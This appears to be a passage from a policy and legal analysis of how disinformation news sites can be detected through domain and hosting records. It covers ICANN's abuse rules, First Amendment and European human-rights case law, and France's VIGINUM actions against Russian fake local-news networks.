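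One Nation, a nonprofit that works with the Senate Republicans' main campaign fund, ran at least six more sites. One was the Alaska Navigator, which called itself "independent news covering the Last Frontier" and named its owner only in small, faint type at the bottom. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* found that the site's domain was registered on 20 March 2026, although it carried an article dated January. The page's code showed that a dummy-content generator had added the article. Registration data can expose this kind of contradiction just as readily on a Russian site.

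| | CopyCop's sites of January 2025 | Metric Media and related networks, 2019 | One Nation's sites, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 35 | At least 450 | At least six |
| Registration or launch | All in one day | 189 launched within a year | One domain dates from March 2026 |
| Technical links | One server | About 25 IP addresses and shared visitor-counting accounts | None reported |
| Articles | Mostly real news rewritten by a language model | Mostly automated stories and press releases | Unsigned political articles and copied news |
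| Stated owner | Hidden | Sometimes named in a privacy policy | Named in faint type |

The domestic networks are also bigger. Metric Media and its relatives had over 1,200 sites, whereas CopyCop's two American batches contain about 150. These counts come from different years, but an investigator who found a new batch of American-sounding newspapers would have good reason to suspect a domestic group first. They would need evidence of who paid for the sites to settle the question. That evidence was easy to get for One Nation's sites because advertisements on Meta named the sponsor, which is how Popular Information found all six.

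A site can be lawful even if its name exactly matches a newspaper's, though such a match is probably the best clue for finding Doppelganger's copies. The California Courier is a conservative site that hides its ownership and has spent over $80,000 on Facebook advertisements since 2021. It has the same name as a 67-year-old newspaper for the Armenian diaspora. The newspaper's publisher had never heard of the site until The Markup contacted him, and he said he didn't know what he could do about it.

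The Alaska Navigator called itself independent when it was not, so it fits the definition of a disinformation site, and a researcher would count a flag on it as correct. But a correct flag doesn't give anybody the right to take the site down. The precision figures in earlier sections therefore overstate the share of flags a government could lawfully act on.

### Honest newspapers with suspicious records

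Honest publishers with little money, like the laid-off reporter in Marlow Falls, can have records much like those of the partisan sites. Some also hide their names and addresses for good reason, such as fear of a violent ex-husband or an angry employer.

Exiled newspapers are at greater risk of being wrongly flagged because censorship forces them to behave like CopyCop's operators. Their staff and servers are outside the country they cover, and they often use Cloudflare to protect against attacks. When a government blocks one of their domains, they move to another or publish mirrors. Reporters Without Borders has hosted mirrors of censored news sites on large cloud services for years. A detector trained on CopyCop's French sites would treat mirrors and a rapid series of new domains as signs of a Russian operation, and might flag the Russian newspapers that the Kremlin drove abroad.

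No published study appears to have measured how often infrastructure classifiers wrongly flag such publishers. An overall false-positive rate can hide the problem almost completely. Let s be the share of innocent sites that belong to small new publishers, f₁ the false-positive rate for those publishers and f₂ the rate for everyone else. The overall rate is then

f = s·f₁ + (1−s)·f₂

Suppose small new publishers own one in a thousand innocent sites, and a detector wrongly flags half of their sites but only 0.95% of the other innocent sites. The overall false-positive rate is 0.001 × 50% + 0.999 × 0.95%, or about 1%. The detector's seller could truthfully advertise that 1% rate even though the detector wrongly flags half of the small new publishers' sites.

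Researchers could measure f₁ directly, at little expense, by taking a list of genuine local papers founded in recent years, including some in exile, and using historical records to reconstruct each site's infrastructure in its first month. Hounsel and colleagues used archived records in a similar way for disinformation sites that had gone offline. If a detector flagged none of 60 of these genuine papers, its false-positive rate for them would very probably be under 5%, since a detector with a 5% rate would flag none of the 60 less than one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). A larger sample could also show whether the detector wrongly flags left-leaning or right-leaning papers more often.

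### What an American court would ask

The First Amendment restricts the government, so Google and OpenAI can leave a dubious newspaper out of their results without a court's permission. A registrar may also refuse a customer if its contracts and other laws allow it. Constitutional questions arise when a public body runs the detector, or orders or pressures companies to act on its results.

Foreign operators have weaker protection. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Their American readers do have these rights, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. A government therefore could not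 simply block every foreign propaganda site. The seizure of Doppelganger's domains avoided this problem by relying on sanctions and trademarks.

In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name, but the Supreme Court ruled for her in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Ohio said it needed the rule to prevent fraud and libel. The Court pointed out that the state had separate laws against election falsehoods, and that this one also covered entirely true leaflets. The same objection applies to a rule that penalises hidden registrants, because most hidden registrants have deceived nobody.

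*McIntyre*'s protection has limits. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring certain political advertisements to name their sponsor. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Court struck down a Colorado rule that made people collecting signatures wear name badges, but spoke approvingly of an affidavit they had to file with the state. Having a registrar check a customer's identity and keep it confidential resembles the affidavit requirement more than the badge rule.

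A site that calls itself "independent news" while a campaign group owns it goes further than using a pen name, because it makes a false claim about itself. That claim alone may still not be punishable. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a man could not be convicted for falsely saying he had won the Medal of Honor, because the law punished the lie without requiring fraud or other specific harm.

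Campaign-finance law exempts news organisations from some of its rules, which gives political groups another reason to look like newspapers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) reports that the operators of a quasi-local site promoting Democratic candidates sought this exemption. An earlier complaint against a company in the Metric Media network, over campaign material made to look like community papers, failed in July 2019. Regulators therefore can't assume that an imitation newspaper has broken election law.

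American courts are much stricter with laws that single out particular content than with content-neutral ones. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town let political signs stay up for months but allowed signs for a church's Sunday service to appear only 12 hours beforehand. The Supreme Court said that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of "the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed". Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

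A law requiring registrars to hold back any domain that an approved classifier gives a high disinformation score could be content-based, even if its text mentions no topic and the classifier reads no articles. Under *Reed*, a law that is neutral on its face is still content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to content, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. The reason for holding back these domains would be that sites like them publish disinformation, and the classifier would have been trained on a list that people compiled partly by reading.

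A defender of the law could answer that it targets disguise, whatever the site's politics. *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) offers some support. The Court held that a rule for billboards that advertise something located elsewhere was content-neutral, even though an inspector has to read the billboard to apply it. By analogy, a rule that depends on whether a "local" paper is really local might be content-neutral too.

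Under existing cases, a rule that exists to suppress disinformation would probably count as content-based, even if it ignores text and is therefore "content-neutral" in this reference's sense. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court said that a law is not neutral if it is concerned with the effects of speech on its audience. A fake newspaper does harm only when readers believe it, whereas malware damages a computer whatever its owner believes. No American court seems to have ruled on a detector like this.

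A rule with a different purpose could fare better in court. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and applied a more lenient standard because the government could justify the law by the risk to Americans' data. But that law depended on who owned the company, and a website's infrastructure rarely proves who owns the site.

Even if a court accepted that the detector was neutral, a law that relied on it might still be struck down. The law in *McCullen* kept people at least 35 feet from abortion clinics, whatever they wanted to say. The Court agreed that the law was neutral but struck it down because it burdened substantially more speech than necessary. A law that held back every flagged domain would face the same objection, because most of the flags would be wrong.

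Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before a judge has found it unlawful. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court overturned an order that had shut down a scandal sheet as a public nuisance over articles it had already printed. EURid's delayed delegation acts earlier, before a site has published anything. The delay is easier to defend as a check on a customer's identity, but a state that ordered it because a domain resembled a disinformation site would face a heavy presumption against the order.

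Informal government pressure may also be unconstitutional. A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, so it wrote to distributors listing titles it considered objectionable and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). An agency that sent registrars a list of flagged domains and hinted at new regulation would be doing much the same thing.

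*Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004) shows how blocking sites by their infrastructure can cut off lawful publishers. Pennsylvania's attorney general told internet providers to block child pornography, which is illegal everywhere in the United States. The providers often blocked whole IP addresses, cutting off more than a million innocent sites along with about 400 targeted ones. That is at least 2,500 innocent sites for each target, compared with about 110 for the detector in the earlier worked example. A federal judge struck down the state's blocking law, finding that it imposed a prior restraint and massively suppressed lawful speech. Pennsylvania had at least identified its targets correctly. A disinformation detector that blocked by IP address would cut off innocent sites that shared an address with a target, in addition to the sites it misclassified.

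### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that pass three tests. A restriction must have a clear basis in law and pursue one of the aims the article lists, such as national security or protecting the rights of others. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", which means it must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to that need. A court therefore considers how much lawful speech the restriction would affect and whether a milder one would be enough.

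In 2012, Vladimir Kharitonov found that his Russian site with news about electronic publishing was unavailable because the authorities had blocked its IP address. They were targeting a different site, a collection of cannabis-themed stories, which had the same hosting company and IP address. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights. The Court did not need to weigh proportionality because the law gave the authorities no proper basis for blocking a lawful site. It also criticised the lack of safeguards, since the authorities did not have to check whether other sites shared the address or tell their owners.

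Kharitonov had only bought shared hosting. Any publisher who can't afford a dedicated IP address runs the same risk wherever an authority acts against IP addresses. Hundreds of thousands of sites can share one of Cloudflare's busiest addresses.

Unlike American courts, European courts do not start by asking whether a measure is content-neutral, and ignoring content can count against a measure. In *Bulgakov v. Russia*, decided on the same day, the authorities had blocked an entire site because of one banned book and kept it blocked after the owner deleted the book. The Court found a violation there too. A registrar that suspends a domain because of its infrastructure score would also take down every lawful article on it.

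Europe leaves more room for acting openly against propaganda. In *RT France v Council* (2022), the EU's General Court upheld a temporary broadcasting ban on the French arm of Russia's state television network. The judges considered the channel's coverage of the invasion of Ukraine, its control by the Russian state, and the ban's limited duration. The EU had evidence about the coverage and state control because it had examined the channel's programmes and ownership. It would have struggled to show a pressing need for a ban with only a website's creation date and server address.

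### Should infrastructure companies police speech at all?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, thinks the companies that keep websites running should generally not judge what those sites publish. A social media platform can delete one post, but a registrar can only disable the whole domain, along with its email. Customers often have no real way to appeal and few alternative providers. Once a company has shown it can remove one kind of lawful speech, governments will ask it to remove others.

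In 2017, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer as a customer and told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to kick it off the internet. He added that nobody should have that power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which despised the site, still called the decisions by Cloudflare and other companies dangerous.

Article 19, a London-based free-expression organisation, argues from human-rights law that courts or similarly independent bodies should decide on blocking, that blocking whole sites is rarely proportionate, and that private companies should not use their contracts to enforce vague rules about speech. This objection is stronger for disinformation than for phishing because "disinformation" is hard to define in law.

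Hounsel and colleagues can answer much of this because their system would only choose sites for a person to examine, and a flag that triggers a review restricts no one. The Tow Center's own work supports this argument. Columbia Journalism Review describes how the center's researchers traced partisan sites with commercial threat-intelligence tools, which security companies use to track attackers. When they published their findings, the sites' owners faced criticism and readers gained information.

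American law also gives the reply some support. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that courts could not hear a challenge to the Army's monitoring of political activity, because the plaintiffs complained only that the program's existence discouraged them from speaking. By that reasoning, a publisher that a government program flagged but took no further action against might be unable to sue.

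The reply holds only if nothing happens to a site until someone has reviewed it, and this condition is easily broken. If a registrar delays a domain during the review, an honest paper may miss the election it was founded to cover. If the reviewer asks an anonymous publisher for her passport, the publisher may give up. If the list of flagged sites leaks, or advertisers buy it, the flag harms those sites without any review. A tired reviewer with a hundred flags to clear may also defer to the score, particularly for an unfamiliar paper with no staff page.

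EU data-protection law limits purely automated decisions that significantly affect people. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and left the decision to the bank. The EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself can count as the decision if the bank relies on it heavily. A company that scores domains and leaves registrars to act might be in the same position when the registrant is an individual.

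The objection from EFF and Article 19 is convincing against automatic suspension but much weaker against research. Safeguards matter most in the cases between these two, where a registrar's fraud team or a government agency receives the flags privately. The safeguards are a written reason for any action, a named reviewer, a quick appeal and published error rates. Human review also means judging content again, which the method was meant to avoid.

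### What the detector has to know about people

A detector that ignores a site's content still needs data, some of it personal. Before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, anyone could look up the home address of a blogger who had registered a domain honestly and had not paid for privacy. The later redaction of registration records made detection harder. Restoring public access would help investigators, but it would also help stalkers, spammers and governments looking for exiled journalists. People running disinformation sites would lose the least privacy because they can register under false names.

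A registry can avoid publishing registrants' data by running the detector itself, as EURid does. The registrant still loses some privacy, because information she gave to buy a domain is also used to judge whether she is likely to mislead the public. European law requires a legal basis for that use and a purpose compatible with the original one. Preventing payment fraud and spam is easier to justify than finding suspicious news sites.

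DNS records carry a different risk, which depends on where a company collects them. The Tow Center's tools included Farsight's DNSDB, a historical database built mainly from traffic between resolvers and the servers that answer them. Records collected there show that somebody looked up a name, but usually don't identify the person. Records collected between a reader's computer and the resolver also include the reader's IP address, so they could show who visits a banned newspaper's or an abortion clinic's website, and how often.

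Privacy and accuracy conflict here. Hounsel and colleagues used features that describe only websites and their registrants, whereas Pereira and colleagues' far more precise classifier relied on records of what Edge users visited. Aggregating such records can protect individual readers if the company that collects them keeps the originals secure and deletes them in time. To get the same results, a government would need access to its citizens' browsing records, or a browser company willing to analyse them on its behalf.

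## ICANN's abuse rules: what registries and registrars must act on

Registrars' contracts with ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit company in California) already require them to act against some domains without waiting for a court. ICANN relies on contracts because no statute gives it power over websites. A company needs a contract with ICANN to run a generic top-level domain such as .news, or to sell names under one, and it can lose that contract if it breaks the terms.

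The abuse rules in these contracts don't apply to country-code domains. They didn't cover Doppelganger's replacement domain 50statesoflie.cc, for example, because .cc is the country code for the Cocos Islands.

### Five harms and a duty to act

Until 2024, registrars had to investigate reports of abuse and "respond appropriately". Murphy (2023), in *Registries and registrars vote 'Yes' to new DNS abuse rules*, called this duty "pretty vague and barely enforceable". Registries and registrars themselves proposed stricter rules in November 2022. According to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2024), both sides agreed at the outset that the rules would not cover abusive website content. The new rules took effect on 5 April 2024.

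They apply to a closed list of harms called DNS abuse, which ICANN's *Advisory* defines roughly as follows:

- Malware is software that runs on a device without the user's consent and disrupts it, gathers sensitive information or breaks into private systems.
- A botnet is a group of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely.
- Phishing means tricking people into revealing sensitive information such as passwords, often through copycat websites.
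- Pharming means redirecting people to a fraudulent site, typically by tampering with DNS, so that even a correctly typed address can lead to the wrong place.
- Spam is unsolicited bulk email, and it counts only when it delivers one of the other four.

CircleID (2023), a news site for the domain industry, traces this list to *Operational Approaches*, a 2019 document from the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network. It describes these as important harms for which action through the DNS is easiest to justify.

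A registrar with "actionable evidence" that a domain is being used for one of these harms must promptly stop or disrupt the abuse. The evidence must be good enough for a reasonable determination. A registry must at least refer the case to the registrar or take action itself. The contracts set no deadline, because the negotiators feared that a fixed one would cause hasty suspensions of hacked sites and slow responses to urgent cases.

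A classifier's score on the day of registration would not be enough, since it only predicts what a domain will be used for. (EURid can hold back .eu names on a prediction because it sets its own rules.)

The rules come close to covering Doppelganger's copies, as one of ICANN's worked examples shows. A registrar receives a report that a link in emails and text messages leads to what looks like a large bank's login page. The customer is new, the domain is five days old, and the site's only public page is that login screen. The registrar suspends the domain within two business days.

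Doppelganger's copies also had blank front pages, but they lacked the login form that makes the bank page phishing. Domain age and a new account help the registrar interpret the evidence but can't replace it.

The registrar in this example has to look at the page, and ICANN expects it to. The exclusion of website content means only that ICANN's contracts don't require registries or registrars to judge what a site publishes.

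### Why ICANN stays away from content

ICANN's bylaws forbid it from regulating services that use domain names, or the content those services carry, outside its technical mission. ICANN adopted this wording in 2016, when the US government gave up its remaining oversight of the domain name system. Many people feared that governments or copyright owners would use control over domain names to police speech everywhere. According to a 2020 article on CircleID, nobody ever granted ICANN authority to regulate content, or intended to.

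ICANN's board has since interpreted the limit strictly. In 2024 it decided that contracts for new top-level domains should exclude even a registry's voluntary promises to restrict content, because ICANN would have to enforce them.

Another reason is that a registrar can only disable a whole domain, including every subdomain. In another of ICANN's examples, someone has put a phishing page on a car dealer's subdomain, and the registrar asks the company to remove the page instead of suspending a domain that many dealers use.

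### Enforcement since 2024

ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations under the new rules in their first two years, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. The investigations contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains. That is small compared with the roughly 4,000 new generic domains that blocklists added each day in September 2025, though registrars presumably handle far more cases without ICANN's involvement.

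In August 2026 ICANN ended a registrar's accreditation over DNS abuse for the first time. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) describes Trustname as a self-proclaimed "bulletproof" registrar whose customers had impersonated banks and a tax agency. Trustname received four breach notices within 78 days. It can no longer sell generic domains, but its customers keep the ones they have. Those domains move to another registrar, which has to deal with any that are still abusive.

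ICANN closed about 14,000 abuse complaints between July 2025 and June 2026 and rejected 97% of them as invalid, so most never reached a registrar. May 2026 alone accounted for 6,045, but the rejection rate is still 95% without that month. A complaint about a harmful site can be invalid, because ICANN checks at this stage whether the complaint falls within its contracts. It would therefore reject even a well-documented complaint about a fake newspaper.

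### Checking a customer's other domains

A registrar that confirms one phishing domain currently has no contractual duty to check whether the same customer owns others. An attacker with a hundred domains may therefore lose them one at a time. ICANN's policy body for generic domains, the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), is working on a rule to change this.

GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), published on 18 August, recommends an "associated domain check". A registrar with actionable evidence against one domain would have to look for related domains and investigate whether they are abusive too. It could consider who owns the account, how the names resemble one another and which name servers they share. The duty would cover only domains at that registrar, and a hacked site would not trigger it.

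The public had 40 days to comment, and the working group was due to start reviewing comments at ICANN's meeting in Bali, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*. A timetable from April in ICANN At-Large's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1* schedules the final report for September 2027. The GNSO's council and ICANN's board would then have to approve it. Most registrars already make such checks, according to EuroDNS's *ICANN 85 Mumbai*, which warns against turning them into a "fishing expedition".

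Investigators used the same kind of search to get from presseneu.de to about a hundred German sites. ICANN's *Associated Domain Discovery*, a researcher's presentation, lists domains such as bitswapf, bitswapn and parcels1 to parcels3, which follow a naming pattern much like that of CopyCop's republicrally.com and republicrange.com. A registrar is better placed to find related domains than Recorded Future or CORRECTIV because it can see which ones share an account or a payment card.

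Using public data, ICANN researchers found at least one associated domain for 56.4% of the newly registered domains that appeared on blocklists during one week in September 2025. Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden* explains that the strictest method linked domains that had the same registrar and name servers and were registered no more than five seconds apart, then kept only those with similar names.

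That last step is essential because, at 177,000 new domains a day, a registrar with a tenth of the market sells one about every five seconds, and unrelated customers who use its standard name servers would constantly appear to be connected. OSIR's *ICANN* (2026) points out that the signals also look like ordinary automation. OSIR has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells domains to automated buyers, but it is right that a company launching twenty local sites would probably use a script too.

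The method found only 4.6% of the domains before the blocklists did. This rose to 10% in a simulation where registration data was available after 30 minutes. The method's yield also depended heavily on one campaign with computer-generated names. For each domain on a free blocklist, the strictest method found 4.39 others that were not yet listed, but only 0.99 without that campaign.

For disinformation sites, the proposed rule has two more serious limits. A fake newspaper can't trigger the check, because it isn't DNS abuse. Even if a phishing domain led a registrar to an account full of fake newspapers, the registrar would have no duty to act against them, because the duty covers only associated domains that are themselves used for one of the five harms.

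People who commented on the proposal want limits on the domain checks. In CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*, Fatima Cambronero argues that a link to an abusive domain should justify investigating a second domain but not prove that it is abusive too. A group representing internet providers wants ICANN to measure false positives and count how many suspended domains are later reinstated.

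This standard is sensible for phishing, because the registrar can check each domain for a fake login page. It is much harder to meet for CopyCop, because the main evidence against most of its American sites from January 2025 was their connection to a few other sites.

### The 2019 framework

Dozens of companies have agreed to go beyond ICANN's list by signing the Framework to Address Abuse, a voluntary agreement that a group of registries and registrars published in October 2019. The framework covers the same five technical harms and adds four kinds of content that signatories should act on even without a court order: child sexual abuse material, illegal online sales of opioids, human trafficking, and specific and credible incitement to violence.

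The framework makes these exceptions because such content threatens human life. An invented story about Kenyan workers or a politician's yachts would not qualify, but a fake newspaper that called for an attack on a named mosque might.

ICANN's contracts and the framework set only minimum requirements. A registrar can prohibit impersonation in its own terms and suspend a copied newspaper site the same day, but it isn't required to, so even a newspaper with good evidence may have to wait.

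### What a trademark owner can do

The owner of a copied newspaper can also use the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which ICANN requires every registrar of generic domains to follow. The newspaper has to prove three things to an independent panel:

1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
2. The registrant has no right to the name or legitimate interest in it.
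3. The registrant registered the domain and is using it in bad faith.

Spiegel.ltd should meet all of these conditions. Its name matches the trademark exactly, and copying Der Spiegel's pages and logo is strong evidence that the registrant acted in bad faith and had no legitimate interest in the name. Someone surnamed Spiegel who used the domain for a family website could keep it, because the surname gives them a legitimate interest. The panel doesn't need to decide whether any article is true.

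If the newspaper wins, it can have the domain cancelled or take it over, but a case usually takes about two months. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles many of these cases, charges $1,500 for one that covers up to five domains and is decided by one panellist, enough to buy 150 domains at $10 each.

A cheaper procedure, Uniform Rapid Suspension (URS), takes about three weeks and costs a few hundred dollars. It covers newer endings such as .ltd and .media but only some of the older ones. The newspaper needs clear and convincing evidence, and it can win only a suspension that lasts until the registration expires. Three weeks is still slow against operators who replaced twelve seized domains within a day. URS would be more useful against copies like leparisien.fans, which the operators registered 17 months before using it, but the newspaper might struggle to prove bad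 faith while the site was still empty.

The Armenian newspaper that shares its name with the conservative California Courier might also have a case, because the UDRP protects unregistered trademarks. It would have to show that people associate those two fairly ordinary words with the newspaper, and that the site's owner chose them to exploit its reputation. The owner could reply that "Courier" is a common name for a newspaper.

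### Who has to prove who they are

An operator who gives false contact details breaks a different set of rules. Under ICANN's contracts, a registrar can suspend or cancel a domain if the registrant knowingly supplied false information or ignored a question about its accuracy for more than 15 days. The registrar must check that an email address or phone number works within 15 days of the sale. In that time, an operator with a language model could publish thousands of articles. ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) wants a review of that time limit.

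The European Union's NIS2 directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, goes further. Its Article 28 requires registries and registrars that serve the EU to keep accurate and complete registration data, including the registrant's name, email address and phone number, and to publish their procedures for verifying it. They must answer justified requests for the data within 72 hours. CircleID's *Attacking DNS Abuse* argues that EU guidelines on the directive have outpaced ICANN's contracts and that ICANN should apply these standards worldwide. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but many missed the deadline.

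How much this would hinder a campaign depends on what "verify" means. Under the directive's preamble, companies should verify at least one means of contact, but a throwaway Gmail address would pass, and CopyCop's operators had plenty of those. An identity document would be harder to fake, but NIS2 doesn't require one for every customer. The right to request data may be more useful to investigators, since anyone who qualifies and has already found one fake newspaper could ask who registered it and look for the same details elsewhere.

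### Three sites under the rules

The table shows how these rules apply to a copy of a newspaper's website that doesn't collect passwords, an invented local paper like the Marlow Falls Courier, and an AI content farm. In these examples, all three sites use generic top-level domains and spread no malware.

| Rule | Copied newspaper | Invented local paper | AI content farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN's duty on DNS abuse | No | No | No |
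| Proposed check of associated domains | Might find it, but no duty to suspend it | Same | Same |
| 2019 framework | No, unless it carries one of the four kinds of content | Same | Same |
| UDRP or URS | Yes, if the name imitates the newspaper's trademark | Only if the name imitates somebody's trademark | Same |
| Rules on contact details | Only if the details are false or unverified | Same | Same |

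A rule covers the deception only when a site copies a real newspaper, and only if that newspaper complains. An invented newspaper has no trademark owner to complain about it. The contracts apply to a content farm in the same way whether people or machines wrote its text.

The rules on contact details could catch all three, but they are a poor way to find deception. A Russian operator with a working email address may pass, while the laid-off reporter could lose her domain if she gave a false street address because she was afraid of someone. She could avoid this by giving her real address, if she trusts the registrar to keep it private.

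### Should the definition be wider?

The first argument for a wider definition of abuse is that the present one misses too much harm. In the 2026 article *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure*, Campling notes evidence that criminals may control a substantial share of new generic domains, and asks whether current measures deal adequately with wider misuse of domain names. The present definition also looks arbitrary to a victim. A registrar must act on a copy of Der Spiegel that asks readers for a password, but can ignore one that tells them their government is about to fall.

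Supporters can also cite ICANN's existing contracts, under which many registries must ensure that registrars' terms forbid customers to engage in "fraudulent or deceptive practices". But ICANN requires only that the clause exist and provide for consequences such as suspension. It doesn't require registrars to suspend everyone who breaks it.

Judging by the earlier cases, I think it would clearly be a mistake to require registrars to act against "disinformation" if they had to interpret the word themselves.

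A registrar earns very little from a $10 domain, so suspending a questionable newspaper would be cheaper than finding out who runs it. The same definition would also apply in every country. Russia has punished "false information" about its army since 2022, and the definition would give its government a new argument for asking foreign registrars to suspend exiled newspapers. A CircleID article about the current policy work recommends a narrow scope and a clear way to challenge suspensions, even for the existing list of abuses.

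A narrower addition to ICANN's rules is easier to defend. ICANN could add impersonation of an existing organisation, where a site copies the organisation's name and design and the organisation confirms the site isn't its own. This would cover Doppelganger's copies, and a registrar could check a complaint about as easily as it checks a fake bank page. It would not cover invented newspapers, because a rule against those would have to define a genuine newspaper.

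Even this version would need an exception for parody. In 2008 the Yes Men, an activist group, helped produce a fake edition of the New York Times, with a matching website, that announced the end of the Iraq war. The diamond company De Beers objected to a mock advertisement on the site and demanded that the registrar, Joker.com, disable the whole domain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation defended the site as parody. If the New York Times had complained, a cautious registrar with a duty to act promptly against impersonation might have suspended the domain.

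Registrars would also have to agree to any change made in the same way as the 2024 amendments. Those amendments needed approval from registrars holding 90% of generic domains, after an adjustment that reduces the weight of the largest companies. ICANN counted registrars that didn't vote as opposed. The amendments passed after both sides had agreed to leave out website content.

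## France's VIGINUM and the other possible operators

France's rules for .fr domains, which ICANN's contracts don't cover, have worked well against CopyCop. The French state agency VIGINUM found nearly 120 fake local news sites that John Mark Dougan's network had created in France since the summer of 2025. Most of their articles were harmless local stories, with some criticism of the government or the mayor mixed in. VIGINUM reported the sites to AFNIC, the .fr registry, which emailed the registrants and asked them to confirm their identities. Nobody replied in 99% of cases, and AFNIC suspended those sites. The process took about six days.

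VIGINUM's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, described the operation to French MPs at a closed hearing in April 2026. The published record is the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026). AFNIC acted because the registrants failed to confirm who they were, so it didn't have to judge any articles.

The identity check worked because VIGINUM had already done the harder work of telling fake sites from honest ones. If 95 of every 100 sites it reports are fake, and one honest publisher in five overlooks AFNIC's email, AFNIC would wrongly suspend one site in every hundred reported. The example detector from earlier finds 90 disinformation sites in a million domains and raises 9,999 false alarms. If AFNIC sent the same email to everyone that detector flagged, and honest publishers overlooked it at the same rate, AFNIC would suspend about 89 disinformation sites and 2,000 innocent ones.

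Fake sites can last longer than six days, because the six days begin when VIGINUM reports a site, which may be months after it opened. The operators can also buy their next domain under .com. If sites did last only six days, replacing 120 domains at $10 each would cost $6,000 a month, twice Dougan's budget.

### What VIGINUM may collect

A decree of July 2021 created VIGINUM within the SGDSN, the secretariat that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister. A second decree, in December 2021, allowed it to process personal data automatically to identify foreign interference. VIGINUM's *Protéger le débat public contre les ingérences numériques étrangères* (2024) explains that the agency works only with publicly accessible material on platforms and websites. The agency therefore has less information about a site's owner than the registrar does.

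In early 2026 the government merged the two decrees and loosened the rules. VIGINUM could previously collect data only from social networks with more than five million visitors a month. Nicolas Roche, who heads the SGDSN, told the MPs that some campaigns start on very small platforms. The new decree removes the threshold and lets VIGINUM keep data somewhat longer.

In return, an ethics and scientific committee gained a larger role in supervising VIGINUM's daily work, including data collection, and now publishes an opinion on its annual report. A representative of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, chairs the committee, and the other members come from diplomacy, law enforcement, science and the media. The committee is not fully independent, because it is attached to the SGDSN, which also runs VIGINUM. The data-protection authority, CNIL, is a stronger check, because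 the government needed its approval for the new decree.

### A legal test that requires reading

VIGINUM can classify an operation as foreign digital interference only if it meets four conditions:

1. It could harm the fundamental interests of the nation.
2. It involves claims that are manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
3. Its spread is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate.
4. A foreign state or other foreign group is directly or indirectly involved.

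Infrastructure can help establish the third and fourth conditions, but it can also mislead. Operators can route their traffic through household connections in a third country to make that country look responsible (Arroyo, Mata Milla and colleagues, 2025, *Analysing Multidisciplinary Approaches to Fight Large-Scale Digital Influence Operations*).

The first two conditions require someone to read the material. Roche told the MPs that VIGINUM is not meant to be a ministry of truth, and Brillant said he never speaks of false information. Both stressed that the agency looks for hidden methods of distribution. That fairly describes most of its work, but the definition, as restated before the Assemblée nationale in the 2025–26 session, still refers to "manifestly inaccurate or misleading" claims of fact.

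Brillant also said that only 20% of operations create false material, while the rest exploit true information. VIGINUM's analysts must therefore usually decide whether accurate information is misleading, which is harder than checking a fact. A fake newspaper that had so far published only weather reports and council minutes might not meet the test. AFNIC could still suspend its domain, since a registry can ask a customer for identification without first finding foreign interference.

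The fourth condition keeps the agency from investigating what French citizens say to one another. It also means that VIGINUM would have no authority over the same 120 sites if a French party built them. Open foreign propaganda is outside its remit too. Roche gave the example of Donald Trump's political movement, which has little need for fake accounts because its leading figures address tens of millions of followers under their own names.

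### The Pravda network

VIGINUM's best-known piece of infrastructure analysis is *Portal Kombat*, a two-part report from February 2024. It describes a network of at least 193 sites that published almost no original material. They automatically copied posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translated them for foreign readers. Older sites in the network were aimed at towns and regions in Russia and Ukraine. In June 2023 the operators added five with names such as pravda-fr.com and pravda-de.com, for readers in Western countries. (*Pravda* is Russian for "truth" and the name of the old Soviet newspaper.)

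The five new sites shared an IP address in Russia, the same page structure and the same sections. Over about three months, they published roughly 150,000 articles, or more than 300 per site per day. VIGINUM used technical links like these to connect them to the older sites. In the second part of its report, it identified TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea, as a participant.

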